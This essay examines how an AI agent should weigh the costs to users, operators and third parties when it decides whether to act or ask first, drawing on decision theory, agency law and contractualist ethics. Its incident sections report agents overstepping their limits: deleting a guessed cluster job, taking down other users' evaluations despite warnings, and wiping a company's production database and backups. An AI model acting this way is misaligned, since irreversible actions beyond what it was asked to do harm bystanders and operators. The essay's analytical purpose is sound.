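# Whose loss function should an agent use when deciding to act or ask?

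## The choice between acting and asking, and who pays for mistakes

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as sending a message, buying a ticket or deleting a file. People instruct agents in ordinary language and leave things out, so an agent is often unsure what to do. It can then act on its best guess or stop and ask.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents went wrong. In one case, which the company has published in adapted form, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", a job here being a computation that runs on a cluster of machines. The agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, picked the one whose name came closest, and tried to delete it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for blocking such an action: the user may have meant a different job, and the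 job the agent picked may have belonged to somebody else. (The filter that does the blocking is a second model, which checks an agent's riskier commands before they run. It is now standard on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.)

The two reasons concern different people. If the agent deletes the wrong one of the user's own jobs, the user loses some hours of computing. If it deletes a colleague's job, those hours are lost by someone who never interacted with the agent. Asking "Do you mean this one?" would have taken a few seconds of the user's time and none of the colleague's.

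### Users, operators and third parties

The user gives the agent its task and usually answers its questions. The operator is the company or person that deploys and configures the agent. A third party is anyone else the agent's action affects. In the case of the cancelled job, the user is whoever typed the instruction, the operator is presumably Anthropic, and the third parties are the other people with jobs on the cluster.

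Users and operators are both principals, meaning parties whose instructions the agent should follow. The term comes from agency law. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the scope of their instructions, uses the American Law Institute's definition of a principal as a person who agrees to have someone else act on their behalf and under their control. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a document on how the company wants its models to behave, similarly defines principals as those on whose behalf Claude acts and whose instructions carry weight. Claude should take third parties' interests into account, but they cannot give it orders. The document also lists Anthropic among the principals and notes that one person can be both operator and user, as when a developer builds an app and then uses it alone.

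*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer science's standard model includes only the agent and the person who programs or uses it, while agency law has long had rules for the third parties an agent deals with. The paper also gives an example of a conflict between the two principals, the user and the operator. A shopping agent finds an item at \$425 and at \$450 and picks the more expensive one because the operator has a deal with that seller, so the user pays \$25 more and the operator benefits.

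### Who pays for a mistake

An agent's error sometimes harms only the user, but often it harms other people too. In its published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a researcher who asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model did what the researcher asked, but in a way that took down all similar evaluations that any user was running, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

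A larger accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which runs software for rental businesses. A coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS lost data and had a 30-hour outage. Its customers had to keep renting things out with bookings missing and spent the weekend reconstructing records by hand, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. No agent could have asked those customers anything, because they were not in the conversation.

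Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give more everyday examples: a change to shared code that alters a colleague's work, or a booking agent that cancels another passenger's trip. They add that the operator may hold a complete technical record of what happened, while the affected person isn't told and can't get it corrected. Economists call harm to people outside an arrangement an externality, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to agents. It also explains why an agent can do more harm than a human assistant. A clerk who misreads a page makes one bad order, but an agent keeps making bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops the agent.

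### Who pays for a question

Asking a question takes time, delays the work and causes annoyance. Most of this burden falls on the user, and its size depends a good deal on who the user is. *LHAW* (2026) tested an agent with different descriptions of its user. One was a supervisor in the session, waiting to answer, and another was a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The agent gained more from each question it asked when the user's time was more valuable.

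Questions also hurt operators, because an agent that constantly stops to ask is a worse product and gets less done. In some setups, nobody is there to answer. Claude Code can run without any interface for reaching a human. If its filter blocks too many actions in that mode, the agent can't ask for help, so the process ends and the rest of the task goes undone.

An agent's question usually doesn't burden third parties, but it can. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies organisations in which several agents share one human overseer, whose attention is scarce. In that setting, one agent's question can delay another agent, and so delay the work of someone who has no stake in the first agent's task.

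The little evidence on how these costs compare comes mostly from users. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct from Reddit posts. In 276 of them, the agent had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, and in 81 it had asked needlessly. These counts don't measure the relative costs of the two failures, or even their relative frequency. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the ranking of failures on Reddit bore no relation to how many of those users had experienced each one. The study also treats the delegating user as the one who bears the consequences of the agent's actions. A colleague whose cluster job was deleted by an agent has no particular reason to post in a forum for users of coding agents, and may not know that an agent was involved.

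### Loss functions, confidence and thresholds

In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, a loss function scores how bad each outcome of each choice is for a stated party or group. The choice of party matters because the same deletion can be a small loss under the user's loss function and a very large one under a colleague's.

Confidence is the agent's estimate of the probability that its proposed action is right. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent rates a set of deletions at 90%, about nine in ten are correct. In their users' experience, many agents are poorly calibrated. Unwarranted certainty accounts for 237 of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, and 13 of the 17 survey participants who rated that failure had experienced it themselves. An agent that is well calibrated on average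 can still be badly calibrated in the cases that matter most. It might be right about nearly all the files in a user's own folders but wrong about half of those in folders that several teams share.

The threshold is the lowest confidence at which the agent acts without asking. With a threshold of 90%, an agent that is 85% sure asks and an agent that is 95% sure goes ahead. The worse a mistake is compared with a question, the higher the threshold should be. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) puts it at 75% when a mistake is four times as bad as a question. Poor calibration undermines any threshold. If an agent reports 95% confidence in its deletions but is right about only 70% of them, a 90% threshold will still let it make them all without asking.

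### An example: clearing old storage

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old files from a company's cloud storage. The agent finds a folder that looks abandoned. It probably is, but it may hold files that another team still needs. The agent can delete the folder or ask the user first. The table gives each party's loss under each outcome, using fictional figures in arbitrary units.

| Outcome | Cost to the user | Cost to the operator | Cost to the third party (the other team) |
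| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent deletes the folder, correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent deletes the other team's files | 20 | 50 | 400 |
| The agent asks first | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The user's loss of 20 from a wrong deletion might represent an embarrassing afternoon, the operator's 50 might represent support work and some damage to its reputation, and the other team's 400 might represent weeks of lost work. A wrong deletion is ten times as bad as a question for the user and fifty times as bad for the operator. The other team's members lose nothing when the agent asks a question, so they would want it to ask whenever there is any doubt.

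The losses are also distributed unevenly, which the ratios do not show. The other team bears 400 of the 470 units lost to a wrong deletion, or about 85%, and has no say in the decision. The user bears about 4% of that loss and two thirds of the loss from a question. A user who considers only their own losses therefore has some reason to find the agent's questions tiresome, and the user's reactions are the ones the operator hears about.

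The table simplifies by putting everyone's losses in the same unit, which assumes that losses are comparable across people. It also leaves out what happens after the agent asks. The user may not know whose files these are, or may click "yes" out of approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them.

### How sure, how bad, and for whom

How sure the agent is, how bad an error would be, and whom it would harm can each change independently of the other two, though they are easy to confuse.

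How sure the agent is depends on its evidence. If the user in Anthropic's case had pasted in the job's exact identifier, the agent could have been far surer of its target, but deleting the wrong job would have done just as much harm. What the agent is sure of also matters. In another incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a code project, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The agent was presumably right that the user wanted old branches gone, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) separates questions about facts (which of two files with the same name does the user mean?) from requests for permission (may the agent delete this file for good?). An agent can have every fact it needs and still lack permission, so confidence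 about the facts does not settle whether the action is right.

How bad an error would be depends on what the action does. Pochampally gives the example of an agent told to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. Permanently deleting the thumbnail is riskier, even though the instruction and the agent's evidence about what the user wants are the same.

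Who would be harmed by a mistake depends on other facts, such as who owns the folder and who relies on it. Anthropic has a category of "honest mistakes" in which an agent misjudges how far the damage from an action could spread, for example by taking a shared resource for one that only a test uses. Models may also give other people little weight in such decisions. Pochampally gave ten models pairs of scenarios that differed in one feature. Making the action irreversible reduced how often models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, while making the result visible to other people had almost no effect. This is weak evidence, because people can see a result without being harmed by it, and each feature was tested in only three families of scenarios.

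Suppose now that the agent gets all of these facts right. It is 95% sure that the folder is abandoned, it is perfectly calibrated, and it knows that a wrong deletion would do 470 units of damage in total. It still can't decide on the user's behalf whether to ask, because it doesn't know how much of that damage would fall on the user. A user who would bear all 470 units would want the agent to ask at the slightest doubt, whereas the user in the table would lose only 20 and would accept far more risk.

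Even with the full table, the agent would not know what to do, because it would still have to decide whose losses to act on. In the storage example, the loss from an error could correctly be given as 20, 50, 400 or 470, and neither better calibration nor a more careful estimate of the damage would settle which figure to use. Using the total, 470, is also a choice, since it counts a unit lost by the other team exactly as much as a unit lost by the person who gave the instruction. A user or an operator could well object to that.

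## How costs and confidence set the threshold

Suppose an agent counts only one party's losses and has confidence p that its proposed action is right. The error cost, L, is what that party loses if the agent acts and is wrong. The cost of asking, c, is what the party loses if the agent asks. Assume for now that a correct action causes no loss and that asking always brings the right answer.

If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the loss is c. Acting is at least as good as asking when (1 − p)L is no larger than c. Dividing by L and rearranging gives:

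p ≥ 1 − c/L

The right-hand side is the threshold, and c/L is the largest chance of a mistake worth accepting to avoid a question. When a mistake costs four times as much as a question, c/L is a quarter and the threshold is 75%, the figure in *Act or Escalate?*. Only the ratio matters, so doubling both costs, or converting both from minutes to dollars, does not change the threshold. If a question costs more than a mistake, the threshold falls below zero and the agent should never ask.

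### Each party's threshold in the storage example

In the storage example, the agent is 95% sure that a folder is abandoned, and it can either delete the folder or ask the user. The table applies the rule to each party's losses separately and then to their sum.

| Whose losses count | c | L | Threshold | Expected loss from deleting at 95% | Choice at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user | 2 | 20 | 0.90 | 1 | Delete |
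| The operator | 1 | 50 | 0.98 | 2.5 | Ask |
| The other team | 0 | 400 | 1 | 20 | Ask |
| All three | 3 | 470 | 0.9936 | 23.5 | Ask |

If the agent counts only the user's losses, it deletes the folder. Deleting gives the user an expected loss of 1, compared with a certain loss of 2 from asking, but exposes the other team to an expected loss of 20. If the agent counts the operator's losses or the total losses instead, it asks, given the same evidence.

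The other team's threshold would be 1 even if a wrong deletion caused it a loss of only one unit, because questions cause it no loss. The size of the team's loss matters only when combined with other people's losses. The user and the operator together would accept a risk of about one wrong deletion in 23, a threshold of 0.957. Adding the other team cuts the acceptable risk to about one in 157. So an agent that is 97% sure would delete the folder if it counted only the user's and operator's losses, but would ask if it counted the other team's too.

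### Chow's reject option and Elkan's cost matrix

The rule is older than AI agents. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) studied pattern recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 and states the rule in modern form. If a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should classify an input only if the probability of the most likely class exceeds 1 − c, which is the threshold above with L set to 1.

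Charoenphakdee and colleagues follow the usual convention that c is below 0.5, so the system never picks a label that is more likely wrong than right. For an agent, c can be higher. If a question costs 60% as much as a mistake, the agent should act whenever its confidence is above 40%, even though some of those guesses are probably wrong. That may be sensible when the agent is choosing the wording of a first draft.

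*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers a more general problem, in which each combination of decision and true state has its own cost. A bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one costs the bank the whole amount. In Elkan's example, approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of it, refusing a legitimate payment costs \$20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth \$20. On those figures, the bank should approve a \$100 payment if it is about 85% sure that the payment is legitimate, but a \$10,000 payment only if it is about 98% sure. An agent that used the same threshold for every payment would get some of them wrong.

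Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. An operator could easily make this mistake with an agent by charging each question 2 units for the user's lost time and also crediting each correct deletion with 2 units of time saved. This counts the same time twice and lowers the user's threshold in the storage example from 0.90 to 0.82.

### What an answer is worth

So far the agent has had one proposed action and one question about it, but often it has several possible actions, and the answer could favour any of them. Decision theorists handle this with the value of information, the expected gain from learning an answer before choosing. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, credit the idea to Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) and an earlier book by Raiffa and Schlaifer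 (1961). According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Raiffa and Schlaifer measured it by the rise in expected utility, while Howard used the most that a person should pay for the answer. The two measures are equivalent for someone who is neutral about risk.

Suppose a user tells an agent to "send the draft to Sam", and there are two Sams, a client and a colleague. The agent thinks the user means the client with probability 0.7 and the colleague with probability 0.3. If a draft meant for the colleague goes to the client, the client sees unfinished work. The opposite mistake only causes a delay. The payoffs are again fictional.

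| Action | The user meant the client (0.7) | The user meant the colleague (0.3) | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: send to the client | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| B: send to the colleague | −5 | 10 | −0.5 |

Without asking, the agent should choose A, which has an expected payoff of 1. If it could get a perfect answer first, it would always choose correctly and receive 10. The answer is therefore worth 9, and the agent should ask if the question costs less than that.

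Asking helps only in the 30% of cases in which the answer changes what the agent does. In those cases the payoff rises from −20 to 10, so the average gain is 30% of 30, or 9. In the other 70%, the user confirms what the agent was about to do. The earlier rule gives the same result. L, the difference in payoff between the right action and the wrong one, is 30 when A is wrong, so (1 − p)L is 9 when p is 0.7. When B is wrong, L is only 15. If asking lowers the payoff by 3, the agent should therefore send the draft to the client without asking only if it is at least 90% sure that the user meant the client, but it can send the draft to the colleague if it is at least 80% sure that the user meant the colleague.

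*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, an assistant program that read a user's email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing. Comparing the expected utility of these options gave two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one. The lower threshold matters for an agent that offers unrequested help, because even a question is a nuisance when the user is very unlikely to want that help.

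The thresholds could also change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for a user who is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that setting a threshold directly implies some set of utilities. All the utilities in LookOut were the user's, which was reasonable because its typical mistake was opening a calendar at the wrong moment.

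### Language-model agents that estimate the value of a question

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a method that makes these comparisons with a language model. The model generates several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve the agent's next action. The agent asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of the question.

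The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When it had examples of other users to draw on, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An agent that other researchers trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR even outperformed an agent that always asked, by about six percentage points.

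These tests subtracted a penalty, c, of 0.0005 for each question, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. With a penalty that small, almost any useful question was worth asking, so REVOIR must have asked few questions because it estimated that most answers would not help. The users were simulated and the researchers chose c, so the results show that the method can use a given c but not what c is for real people. REVOIR also assumes that the agent and the user share one reward function, with no separate term for anyone else's losses.

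*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell valuable questions from worthless ones. In each of 43 planning tasks, a simulated person held facts missing from the agent's records, and a mathematical solver worked out which of those facts changed the best plan. In a task about scheduling rides, for example, one vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changed the best plan, but the other vehicle's 10:40 deadline did not. Four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that did not. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of the tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

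A fact can matter a great deal to the user and still not be worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit from \$3,250 to \$2,800, but the best blend stayed the same. Asking about the price would not have changed what the agent did.

### Whether people ask in this way

Under the rule, the expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × L, so uncertainty should matter most when a mistake would cause a large loss. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether people behave this way.

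In the first, 125 people chose how to respond to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" The researchers varied whether the customer's likely preference was known and whether the bar's list of drinks was long or short. Uncertainty about what the customer wanted led people to ask for clarification more often when the list was long (a regression estimate of 1.58, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 2.48), but had no clear effect when it was short (−0.21, from −0.99 to 0.58). With a short list, uncertain participants more often listed everything. This fits the prediction, but the study varied only the effort of giving a long answer, and a mistake would have done little harm.

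The second experiment, with 120 participants, did vary the cost of a mistake. A friend might say "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. In other scenarios, a mistake meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask or act. Ratings for asking were about 20 points higher with some uncertainty than with none, but did not rise further with more. A fixed threshold could produce that pattern, because a blind guess is right half the time with two cabinets and a third of the time with three, and both probabilities are well below the threshold for any mistake that costs much more than a question.

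Raising the cost of a mistake increased the ratings for asking by only 4.5 points, which seems small for the difference between a cabinet and a sledgehammer. The paper concludes that uncertainty and cost reinforced each other in both experiments, but the evidence from the second is weak. Uncertainty raised the ratings for asking by 21.2 points when the cost of a mistake was high and by 18.6 when it was low. The intervals around these estimates overlap heavily, and the paper reports no test of the difference. Tsvilodub and colleagues also note that a tediously long answer and a broken door have no obvious common unit. The formula requires c and L to be in the same unit.

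### Actions that people can undo or preview

The simple rule assumes that the agent knows L and that people's answers are correct, but often neither is true. It also treats every mistake as final. A reversible mistake causes a smaller loss if someone notices it in time.

Suppose the agent in the storage example moves the folder to a trash area for 30 days instead of deleting it. Restoring the folder would cost the parties 20 units in total, and the other team would notice the problem in time in nine cases out of ten. The expected cost of a mistake falls from 470 to 65 (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 470), and the threshold for the total falls from 0.9936 to 0.954. Most of the 65 comes from the one case in ten in which the team doesn't notice in time. If the agent also told the team what it had moved, and they then always noticed in time, the threshold would fall to 0.85.

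Nguyen-Hien and colleagues studied a version of this in a question-answering test, comparing cases where the agent's answer was final with cases where the simulated user could correct it. When corrections were available, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall, counting both questions and corrections, while the other methods in that comparison asked more questions. But a mistake with another team's files can do more damage before anyone corrects it than a wrong answer in a chat, and it affects people other than the user who would correct it.

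A preview can also reduce the harm from mistakes. LookOut showed its draft appointment so that the user could edit it before saving, and if it could not work out the day, it showed the whole week. Horvitz recommends that a program do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. However, a preview takes some of the user's attention, and the user can catch only the mistakes they recognise. A user who doesn't know that another team relies on a folder will approve its deletion even after seeing a preview.

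### Long tasks

Agents often take many steps to finish a task, and a threshold that looks strict for one step can be lax for the whole task. If an agent is right 95% of the time at each of ten steps and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. Early mistakes can also spoil later steps. If an agent builds a quarterly report around calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters, it has to redo all the work that depended on them.

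Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes over a task. They gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. They counted a case as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On a benchmark of tool use, agents that never learned the missing goal had a success rate of 0.40. Supplying the goal after 10% of the steps raised the rate to 0.78, but supplying it after 30% raised the rate only to 0.50, and supplying it after 70% brought no gain. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. The samples were small, with 5 to 28 cases for each kind of information.

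Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound. If a fraction C of the agent's work already depends on the missing information and cannot be redone, the answer is worth at most 1 − C of what it was worth at the start. In the simple rule, this replaces L with L(1 − C). With the user's figures of 2 for a question and 20 for a mistake, the threshold is 0.90 at the start and at most 0.80 once C reaches 0.5. An agent should therefore ask about its goal early, when the answer is worth the most. But it can ask too early, about something it would soon have found out itself.

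An agent can also go wrong by looking only one question ahead. In Tang and colleagues' ride-scheduling task, a 25-minute limit on each ride affected the best plan only once the other hidden facts were known. An agent that valued questions one at a time would at first have seen no value in asking about the limit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their own one-step-ahead method myopic for a similar reason.

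### Miscalibrated confidence

The rule assumes that p is the true chance of being right, so an overconfident agent will sometimes act when it should ask. Errors in confidence matter only when they put the agent on the wrong side of the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. They therefore train classifiers to learn only which side of the threshold a case falls on, because deep neural networks often give unreliable probabilities.

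When a system's confidence figures are wrong but still rank cases in the right order, Elkan suggests that the designer test the system to find which reported figure corresponds to the accuracy they need. For example, if an agent is right 90% of the time when it reports 97% confidence, a user's threshold of 90% becomes a reported 97%.

This remedy fails if the agent is less reliable in shared folders than in the user's own but reports the same confidence for both, because no single cut-off can separate the two groups. The operator would have to calibrate the agent separately for shared folders, where other people's losses are also largest.

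Very high thresholds are hard to check even when the agent is well calibrated. If everyone's losses count in the storage example, the agent should delete a folder only if the chance of a mistake is below about one in 157. Someone would have to check at least two thousand deletions to distinguish that error rate from one in 100 with reasonable confidence.

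## Whose losses should count

An agent can apply the threshold rule to anyone's losses, and in the storage example, whether it deletes the folder or asks depends on whose losses it counts. The four main candidates are the user's losses alone, the operator's alone, everyone's, and the principals' losses within limits that protect third parties.

Two harder cases show the difference between them more clearly. In the first, the agent asks about the folder and the user replies, "It might be another team's, but delete it anyway. I'll take the risk." The user knowingly accepts the risk, but the other team would bear most of the loss.

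The second case involves a phone app with ten million customers. An engineer has put an agent in charge of releasing updates, and the latest one makes the app open slightly faster. The agent is 95% sure that the update is harmless. If it is wrong, the update will silence an alarm on one old phone, whose owner has diabetes and relies on the alarm to wake her when her blood sugar falls. The agent can release the update tonight or wait for the engineer to check it tomorrow. Waiting costs each customer a thousandth of a unit, or 10,000 units in total. A silenced alarm would cost the one customer 100,000. (These figures are fictional too.)

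### The user's losses alone

One argument for counting only the user's losses is that the agent works for the user and so owes the user loyalty. Another is that people are entitled to decide which risks to run in their own affairs, so the agent should weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of a question as the user would.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, treats loyalty as a central duty. But the user may not be the only principal. The Restatement allows several people to appoint the same agent, and an agent that acts for two principals in a deal between them must treat both fairly. A defender could reply that operators deploy agents to serve users, so the operator should give way when the two conflict. That is a good reply about a shopping agent that steers its user to a more expensive seller, but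 it gives no reason to ignore the other team.

The duty of loyalty is also too narrow to show that an agent should count only its principal's losses. The specific duties of loyalty in the Restatement are mostly prohibitions. An agent must not profit from its position at the principal's expense, compete with the principal, or use the principal's secrets for someone else. An agent can check before deleting a stranger's files without doing any of these things.

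The argument from autonomy covers only the user's own affairs, which make up 20 of the 470 units at stake in the storage example. A user's loss function can include some of the harm to others, but only if the user knows about them and cares. A user who would feel awful about destroying another team's work might put the loss at 100 instead of 20, which would raise the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98. The user who says "I'll take the risk" may neither know nor care about the other team, and the agent would then delete the folder. In the app case, the agent would consider how much trouble the engineer might get into, but would ignore the customers' convenience and the danger to the woman with diabetes unless the engineer cared about them.

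### The operator's losses alone

The operator chooses where the agent runs and what it can access. The operator also pays for the damage when things go wrong and has to answer for it publicly. On this argument, the operator's losses already reflect everyone else's, so the agent needs no other loss function.

Control over a risk is a poor reason to count only the controller's losses. A company that runs a dam can't ignore the houses downstream just because it alone operates the gates. Even if only the operator is in a position to set the threshold, it could set one that reflects other people's losses.

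Operators often don't pay for all the harm their agents cause, because victims can't trace the harm to an agent or would spend more on a lawsuit than they could recover. If the operator did pay for everything, its losses would include everyone's, but in the storage example it loses 50 when the other team loses 400. If that team could never find out who deleted its folder, the operator's loss might fall from 50 to 5. Its threshold would then fall from 0.98 to 0.80, even though the harm to the team would be the same.

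One could change who is liable and leave the agent's loss function alone. Suppose the law made the operator pay the other team's 400 on top of its own 50. Its threshold would rise to about 0.998, above the 0.9936 that comes from adding up everyone's losses. The agent would then ask too many questions, because the operator would pay for other people's losses from mistakes but not for the user's time. Annoyed users would press the operator to have the agent ask less, but the two pressures might not balance.

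Contracts can also reduce the operator's losses without reducing the harm. If the user who accepts the risk promises to reimburse the operator, the operator has less reason to be careful, but the other team is in as much danger as before. In the app case, if the company counted only its own losses, it would weigh making ten million customers slightly happier against the chance that somebody traces a medical emergency to its update.

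### Everyone's losses

The case for counting everyone's losses assumes that harm matters whoever suffers it and that losses to different people can be added. In the storage example, counting everyone gives the threshold of 0.9936, so the agent asks. The user's willingness to take the risk makes almost no difference, because removing the user's 20 units from the total lowers the threshold only to 0.9933.

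One objection to counting strangers' losses equally is that people may favour their own projects, and an agent acting for someone may do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar complaint about utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the greatest total well-being: it leaves them too little room for lives of their own. But asking a question is a small sacrifice. The encyclopedia quotes a principle from T. M. Scanlon, a philosopher critical of utilitarianism, under which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when doing so takes only a slight or even moderate sacrifice. That principle concerns preventing the harm itself, and a question usually prevents only a small chance of harm, so the principle does not settle how many questions are too many. Someone who finds equal concern too demanding could also give strangers' losses less weight.

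Adding losses together can also justify a serious risk to one person for small benefits to many. In the app case, waiting produces a loss of 10,000 units, while releasing the update has an expected loss of 5% of 100,000, or 5,000. By this rule, the agent should release the update, even though a woman then has a one-in-twenty risk of sleeping through a medical emergency so that ten million people can open an app slightly faster a day earlier.

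Many philosophers think this kind of reasoning is mistaken. Scanlon's alternative, contractualism, holds that an action is right only if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints can't be added together to outweigh a large one. Rüger (2018) illustrates this in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann, and they would also have the agent wait.

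But refusing to add losses also has odd results. The encyclopedia discusses a case from John Taurek in which a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. Each of the six would have the same complaint about being left to drown, so the lifeguard may have to toss a coin. Contractualists have tried to avoid this by letting the lone swimmer's claim cancel out one of the five, which leaves four unopposed claims on the first rock.

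A case based on Derek Parfit's work is harder for contractualists, because the complaints are not quite equal. Either one person suffers agony for a hundred years, or a million people suffer it for a day less. The one person has the strongest individual complaint, yet it seems clearly worse for the million to suffer. Some contractualists accept the uncomfortable conclusion that the one person should be spared, while others treat the complaints as equal and favor sparing the larger group.

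Adding losses therefore seems reasonable when they are of similar size, such as when either one team or five other teams would each lose a week. It is much harder to defend when it lets a huge number of trivial gains outweigh a danger to someone's life.

### The principals' losses, within limits

On a fourth view, the agent uses its principals' losses but must not expose third parties to certain risks. The argument is that principals may pursue their own interests without giving everyone equal weight, but no one may put a person at risk merely because others would gain.

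In the storage example, an agent that is 97% sure would delete the folder if it counted only its principals' losses. A limit might forbid permanently deleting files that could belong to another team, and the agent would then have to ask or use the trash. The user who accepts the risk can waive protection against their own loss of 20, but not against the other team's loss of 400. In the app case, the agent waits.

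A rule that gives strangers' losses no weight up to a limit and stops the agent beyond it may seem arbitrary. Its defenders could soften it by giving those losses some weight below the limit too.

A more basic problem with the ban on risking harm to some for the gain of others is that, applied strictly, it would rule out all action. Fried (2011) makes this argument in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, on the grounds that nearly all ordinary, useful conduct carries some risk of injuring somebody. Her paper is about bodily harm, but the point applies equally to files, since an agent always risks making a harmful mistake when it sends an email or edits a shared document. The ban therefore has to be replaced by a limit on acceptable risk, and any limit above zero allows some people to gain from a risk to others. Fried concludes that principles for risky conduct can't avoid trading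 one person's interests against another's.

### Judging a risk before or after the harm

Contractualists have two ways of deciding how strongly someone can object to a risk. Ex post contractualists look at how things turn out and ask what objection the person who ends up worst off could make. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects beforehand and discount a possible harm by how unlikely it is. Fried says the ex post approach "proves too much" and the ex ante approach "proves too little".

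Suppose that agents across many companies delete 10,000 folders, each with 97% confidence that the folder isn't needed. About 300 teams will lose files they need. If we judge complaints ex post, each of those teams can point to a loss of 400 that asking, at a loss of 3, might have prevented, and nobody who would have had to answer a question has a comparable complaint. The same would be true at 99.9% confidence, when about ten teams would lose files, so the agents would always have to ask.

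Frick (2015) defends the ex ante approach in *Contractualism and social risk*. In an example that Rüger discusses, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If all the children get the second vaccine, about a thousand will die, so an ex post contractualist chooses the first. For one child, Ann, full health might be worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine then gives her 8 and the second an expected 9.99, so the second is better for her, as it is for every other child. Whatever happens, we could tell each child that we did what was best for them at the time. Scanlon originally took the ex post approach but later changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

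Applied to agents, this reasoning can lead back to adding up losses. Suppose every team in a company uses agents and also keeps files that other teams' agents can reach. Over many cases, each team bears its share of the questions and of the lost files. Each would then want the threshold of 0.9936, which minimises the total loss. Fried makes the general point that when risks and benefits are evenly spread, the choice that is best for each person beforehand is roughly the one that is best in total.

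She regards uneven cases as exceptions when the harm is bodily, but they are probably more common with agents. Someone who never uses an agent can still lose a booking or a file because of one, and gets little in return.

Rüger raises a different problem by imagining a villain who holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose between two options. He will either shoot the one person whose box is not bulletproof, or shoot at the other 25, whose boxes will stop the bullets but crack, scarring them permanently. Suppose death is a loss of 10 and a scar is a loss of 0.5. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists of both kinds tell you to save that person. If the boxes are opaque, however, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, so each one's expected loss is about 0.38 if the villain shoots at that box and 0.48 if he shoots at the others. Frick's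 view now implies that you should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger finds it incredible that painting the boxes could make this difference, and argues that the ex ante approach reintroduces aggregation.

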